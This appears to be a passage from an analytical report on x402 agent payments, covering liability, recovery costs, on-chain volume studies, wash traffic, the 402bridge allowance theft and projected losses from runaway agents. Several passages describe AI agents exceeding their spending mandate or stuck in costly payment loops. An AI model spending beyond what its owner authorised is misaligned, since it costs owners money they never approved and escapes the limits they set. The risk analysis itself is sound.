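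*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by the Emerging Payments Association Asia that the Asia-Pacific region has no agreed standard for who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. An agent's owner therefore can't cancel a purchase merely because nobody saw it. If the seller took the money and delivered nothing, the owner has a claim for breach of contract. The owner may also have a claim against a wallet company that promised a $50 limit and allowed $500 in spending, unless the company's terms exclude or cap its liability.

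### The cost of pursuing $500

Even a valid claim may cost more to pursue than it recovers. If identifying and contacting each seller takes ten minutes, that costs $5 per seller at $30 an hour. Whether recovery is worthwhile then depends on how many sellers received the 10,000 payments.

| Sellers | Average claim | Cost of contacting them all | Left if every seller repays in full |
|---|---|---|---|
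| 1 | $500 | $5 | $495 |
| 10 | $50 | $50 | $450 |
| 100 | $5 | $500 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $0.50 | $5,000 | −$4,500 |
| 10,000 | $0.05 | $50,000 | −$49,500 |

If sellers repay a share q of the money, the effort is worthwhile only when

number of sellers < q × $500 / $5 = 100q

If sellers repay half the money, the owner breaks even at 50 sellers. Ten minutes may also be too low an estimate. The owner needs the agent's logs to match payments on the blockchain to web addresses. A lawsuit costs far more. If filing costs $30 per defendant, suing ten sellers costs $300 in filing fees, in addition to the time spent on the cases.

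Software could make refund claims much cheaper to file. At one cent per claim, asking 10,000 sellers to return five cents each would cost $100, and the agent's owner would recover more than that if the sellers repaid over a fifth of the money. But a seller can't afford to have a person investigate a five-cent claim. If it refunds every claim automatically, dishonest buyers can use its service for free, so it has good reason to ignore all such claims.

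## How much money moves and how much is known to have been lost

Owners cannot have lost more through payments than their agents paid out. Owners rarely recover misspent money. x402 settlements are public, and several groups have counted them.

In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11,641,544 settlements on Base over 30 days, using data they collected on 3 August 2026. The payments totaled about $639,049 and went from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers.

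Nothing on the blockchain labels a payment as x402, because the web request and the 402 response happen elsewhere. Jin and colleagues therefore started from a public index of 21 facilitators, which used 105 addresses on Base:

1. They collected the transactions that those addresses sent or that the facilitators' settlement contracts handled.
2. They read the payer, recipient and amount from each payment instruction.
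3. They kept a payment only if the USDC contract had recorded a transfer with the same payer, recipient and amount.

The method removes duplicates and screens out ordinary USDC transfers, but it can't distinguish among payments started by agents, simple scripts and people.

The averages follow from the totals:

$639,049 / 11,641,544 = $0.055 per payment

11,641,544 / 16,892 = 689 payments per buyer

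$639,049 / 16,892 = $38 per buyer

That is about 23 payments and $1.26 a day for each buyer. The average seller received 138 payments and $7.58 over the month. "Buyer" and "seller" here mean addresses, so an owner with 20 wallets counts as 20 buyers.

### What the averages hide

Jin and colleagues publish totals and averages but no distribution, so readers can't tell how many buyers spent $1 and how many spent $10,000. The average would still be 689 payments per buyer if 16,891 buyers made ten payments each and the remaining one made 11.5 million.

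An earlier study, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), shows how payments on the same network were distributed among payers. The paper, which shares an author with *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, counted 136.7 million settlements on Base over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They came from 491,587 paying addresses, an average of 278 each. But 112 addresses made more than half of the payments, averaging over 610,000 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 140.

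A single customer can greatly change the total number of payments. On 9 June, one address began paying one other address, and the daily count on Base rose by about 395,000. Jin and colleagues measured an average of 388,051 payments a day over 30 days, so the pair can't have kept up its full pace throughout that period unless their index omitted its facilitator. At half that pace, the pair would still have made about half of all the payments, and the other buyers would have averaged about 340 each, compared with 689 for all buyers. The data from Ling and colleagues stop on 23 June, so they don't show whether the pair was still active in July.

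More is known about the size of individual payments. According to wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that more than 87% of x402 payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. The ten-cent cap that many client libraries use by default would have allowed all of them.

### A ceiling of $639,049, and what lies outside it

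Buyers can't have lost more than $639,049 through that channel in that month, even if all 11.6 million payments were useless. The runaway agent's loss in the weekend example would be 3% of that sum.

The ceiling applies only to what Jin and colleagues counted, and Base is only part of x402. In their paper on attacks, Ling and colleagues cited a public dashboard on the analytics site Dune that showed Base with 54% of all x402 transactions by May 2026, Solana with 35% and Polygon with 10%. *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions for the first time* (2026), published by Solana Compass, a site devoted to Solana, puts Solana's share of monthly volume at about 70% by mid-August.

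Data from the company Token Terminal give a rough ceiling for all networks. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* reports that the company counted 66.3 million payments in 90 days, or about 22 million per 30 days, nearly twice the figure for Base. In the busiest week of the year, agents made 8.7 million payments worth about $367,950, or four cents each. If payments averaged the same amount over the 90 days, they totaled about $2.8 million, a little under $1 million a month.

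The XRP Ledger, another blockchain, adds many payments but little money. Adrian's *x402-Zahlungen* (2026) gives an average of 525,618 payments a day for early October, more than Base had in July. COINTURK's *XRPL'de agentic ödemeler 13 milyon işlemi aştı* (2026) puts the total at 13.5 million payments, worth 6,982 XRP plus about 12,010 units of a dollar stablecoin. If one XRP is worth $2, that is about $26,000, or a fifth of a cent per payment.

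Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM, found that USDC made up 99.6% of x402 value on the larger networks (Base, Solana and Polygon). The rival protocol MPP also started small, settling about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks, from mid-March 2026, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

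Unlisted facilitators are a more serious gap, because anyone can run one. Ling and colleagues also counted every signed USDC authorization on Base, whoever submitted it. Listed facilitators handled 97.5% of the payments but only 5.7% of the money, $44.1 million out of $772 million. Most of the rest probably has nothing to do with x402, but a large x402 payment through an unlisted facilitator would be hard to spot there. Bitquery, another data company, used a looser counting rule and got $2.59 billion for August alone, or $317 million without a single contract that moves USDC between networks.

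Finally, the ceiling doesn't cover thefts that use a token allowance instead of a payment authorization.

### About $50 million since launch

Totals for the value x402 has handled since May 2025 differ by more than a factor of three. BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain infrastructure company, repeats Coinbase's totals from late April 2026, which include 69,000 active agents. Visa's figures are lower because it adjusts the raw volume.

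| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, same period, looser rule | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Coinbase, via BlockEden.xyz | From launch to late April 2026 | 165 million | About $50 million |
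| Visa | Since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

Apart from Visa's, the totals are all roughly $50 million. Hodge covers more networks and a longer period than Ling and colleagues but finds slightly less money, so the two probably used different lists of facilitators.

Most of the payments on Base took place in two months at the end of 2025. In the table, the figures up to January are from Ling and colleagues, and the last row is from Jin and colleagues. The October and January payment counts are the number of payers multiplied by the average number of payments per payer.

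| Period | Payments on Base | Paying addresses | Payments per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 4.0 million | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 64.3 million | 118,764 | 541 |
| December 2025 | 43.0 million | 46,791 | 920 |
| January 2026 | About 12.1 million | 14,581 | 832 |
| 30 days to about 3 August 2026 | 11.6 million | 16,892 | 689 |

The number of payers was already falling while the number of payments grew rapidly. The steepest lasting drop began on 1 January 2026, the day the largest facilitator started charging a fee for each settlement. Several heavy users shut down in the same weeks, and Ling and colleagues don't try to separate the two causes.

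A widely repeated count of about 75 million x402 transactions a month doesn't match the figures above. In July 2026 the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reported 75 million transactions worth $24 million over a recent 30-day period, and Solana Compass still gave 75.41 million a month in August. Token Terminal counted fewer payments than that in 90 days. The 75 million figure may date from late 2025. In the A402 paper, Li and colleagues give $24 million as the total for x402's first seven months, so somebody may also have mistaken a cumulative total for a monthly one.

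### How much of the traffic is artificial

For much of x402's history, anyone could inflate its payment count almost for free because facilitators paid the gas. Public rankings listed services by number of completed transactions. Ling and colleagues traced where the payers' money came from and where it went next, then sorted the settlements on Base into three groups.

| Group | What the records show | Share of payments | Share of money |
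|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or all the money stayed within a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group the researchers could link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made nearly all the payments from wallets to themselves. They made 27 million in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. In the largest internal group, lnpay, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address. That address received $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the account that had funded the wallets, so the net cost was $6,917.

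Internal payments could still serve real demand, because a company that holds wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern. Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent. One example of this uncertainty is t54, a company that processes agents' payments. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* reports that t54's system has handled over 20 million payments by agents, of $0.001 to $0.01 each, without a person approving any. Ling and colleagues attribute 29.5 million settlements on Base to a group that includes t54, and under 1% of those reached anyone outside the group. The XRP Ledger count that Adrian reports comes from t54's own dashboard.

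Some of the traffic is artificial, and a wallet that pays itself loses nothing, so the most that could have been lost is less than the headline totals imply. The unattributed payments came to $12.8 million over 280 days, but only $187,861 of that, or about $20,000 a month, could be shown to have reached a seller in Coinbase's directory. Dishonest sellers in the directory could have taken at most that much from strangers on Base, unless the researchers misclassified some real customers as internal. Of the 624 listed recipients that ever received a payment, half had received less than $4 in total and 97 had reached $100. Very few of them, if any, could have been collecting $10,000 in small sums.

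Hodge estimated how much of the traffic comes from agents. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that appeared to come from agents, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. For 2026, he estimates the agents' volume at $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

That figure isn't a reliable ceiling on agents' losses, because the method can leave some of them out. The test identifies agents partly by the variety of prices they pay, and classes an address that repeats one price as a script. Hodge admits that this may miss agents with a single purpose. It would also miss an agent stuck in a loop of five-cent calls. The screen for sellers with few buyers could remove a new seller that had only a few victims.

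Ling and colleagues trained a model on human judgments of payers' behavior, and it flagged 88% of the unattributed payers as resembling manufactured traffic. They warn that real agents share many of these habits, such as fixed prices and regular timing. An agent stuck in a loop would look even more like manufactured traffic.

### Documented losses

The clearest theft connected with x402 happened on 27 October 2025 at 402bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. Users had given its contract allowances to spend their USDC. According to ForkLog's *402bridge loses over 17,000 USDC* (2025), someone obtained a private key, transferred ownership of the contract, and used one of its functions to take 17,693 USDC still covered by those allowances. The thief then exchanged the USDC for 4.2 ether and moved the ether to another network.

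According to a report posted on the crypto exchange MEXC, 227 users were affected in 28 minutes. That makes the average loss about $78. 402bridge said it had to keep the key on a server connected to the internet. The security company GoPlus blamed excessive allowances, while SlowMist, another security company, suggested an insider may have been responsible.

The thief drew on existing allowances, so a per-transaction cap or a daily total in the client would never have applied. The loss did not come from small charges adding up, and it was limited only by the size of each allowance and the money in each wallet.

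The table sets the theft beside the other losses that carry a dollar figure. A dash marks a missing date.

| Date | Sum | What happened | Small repeated payments? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $17,693 | Theft from 402bridge users through allowances | No | ForkLog and MEXC |
| — | $100,000 | Hack of aixbt, an AI trading agent | Not reported as such | A headline linked from MEXC |
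| Between 2023 and 2026 | About $2,150 | Largest confirmed overrun in Khan's catalogue | No, API charges | Public bug report |
| 2024 or 2025 | $47,000 | Two agents in an 11-day conversation | No, API charges | One account, unconfirmed |
| October 2024, as dated | $8,400 | Weekend loop of API calls | Possibly | Anonymous quotation from a vendor |

The table excludes attacks that researchers staged on x402 services, because they used test money or the researchers' own. Only one row, the anonymous quotation, might describe a drain through small x402 payments. The confirmed theft was a sweep of whole balances.

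### What a lack of reports can show

A short list of known losses is better evidence about sudden thefts from many wallets than about some other kinds of loss. The 402bridge theft was public within a day, although it involved less than $18,000. Security companies watch for sudden transfers out of many wallets, so a $1 million theft of this kind would be very hard to hide. If nobody has reported one, that is some evidence that none has happened.

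Slow drains are another matter. An owner who has lost $38 has little to gain from reporting it, and may not know. In the card fraud case that the FTC brought, about one victim in 1,300 complained to the agency. If agents' owners reported losses at that rate, and independently of one another, the chance that 1,000 victims would produce no report at all is

(1 − 1/1,300)^1,000 ≈ 46%

At $38 each, those 1,000 victims would have lost $38,000, or 6% of what Jin and colleagues counted in a month. If one victim in 50 reported a loss, it would be practically impossible for none of the 1,000 to report. How much can be inferred from the lack of reports therefore depends almost entirely on the reporting rate, which nobody has measured for agents.

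Blockchain records don't show how much has been lost, because they don't show whether an owner wanted a payment. In their studies, Jin, Ling and Hodge measured traffic and did not try to identify losses.

Bug reports offer a partial check. Jin and colleagues also classified 377 engineering problems from 75 public projects that connect agents to blockchains. Missing security controls were the most common problem, with 118 reports. Only nine reports concerned payment settlement. In the examples they describe, sellers delivered without being paid or rejected a valid payment, and no buyer paid too often. Only one of the nine received a substantive response from the project, which may discourage people from filing more.

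### Small losses or untested limits

One can read these figures as reassuring. In July the average buyer on Base paid $38, and all buyers together paid less than $640,000. Much of the earlier traffic was operators moving their own money around. Even the 402bridge thief, who could take whatever users had approved, got an average of $78 per wallet. If most owners put $50 in a wallet and refill it by hand, an agent that fails completely costs each of them $50.

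These figures measure what agents spent, and none of the studies measured how much money agents could reach. If an agent spends $38, it adds $38 to the total whether the buyer's wallet holds $40 or $10,000. Losses may have been small because the limits worked, or because few agents had access to enough money to need them.

The payment systems would do little to slow a bad loop. If the three self-paying wallets of November 2025 made equal numbers of payments from 13 to 28 November, each made about 400 a minute. At five cents a payment, one wallet would spend $1,200 an hour at that pace, four times the rate in the weekend example.

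Total losses through x402 have almost certainly been small so far, because there wasn't much money to lose. I think they are therefore weak evidence of how the limits would perform with larger sums. Wallet companies could help settle the question by publishing how much money agents' wallets hold, how many refill automatically, and how often a limit on total spending has blocked a payment.

A simple projection shows how much depends on the balance. Suppose Base keeps its 16,892 buyers, each with one agent, and in the same month 17 of those agents (about one in 1,000) repeat the weekend loop, spending $300 an hour for 64 hours.

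| Money each agent can reach | Total within reach of all agents | Lost by the 17 agents |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $844,600 | $850 |
| $5,000 | $84.5 million | $85,000 |
| Unlimited automatic refills | Whatever is in the accounts behind the wallets | $326,400 |

The software is equally faulty in every row, and no payment exceeds five cents. With unlimited refills, 17 agents would waste about half as much as all 16,892 buyers spent in the month that Jin and colleagues measured.

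The way people fund these wallets appears to be changing. According to Chainalysis figures reported by wallstreetONLINE, the median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. People may be setting up a wallet for one job and putting in a few dollars, which would keep losses small. Software may also be funding the wallets automatically, in which case losses might not stay small.
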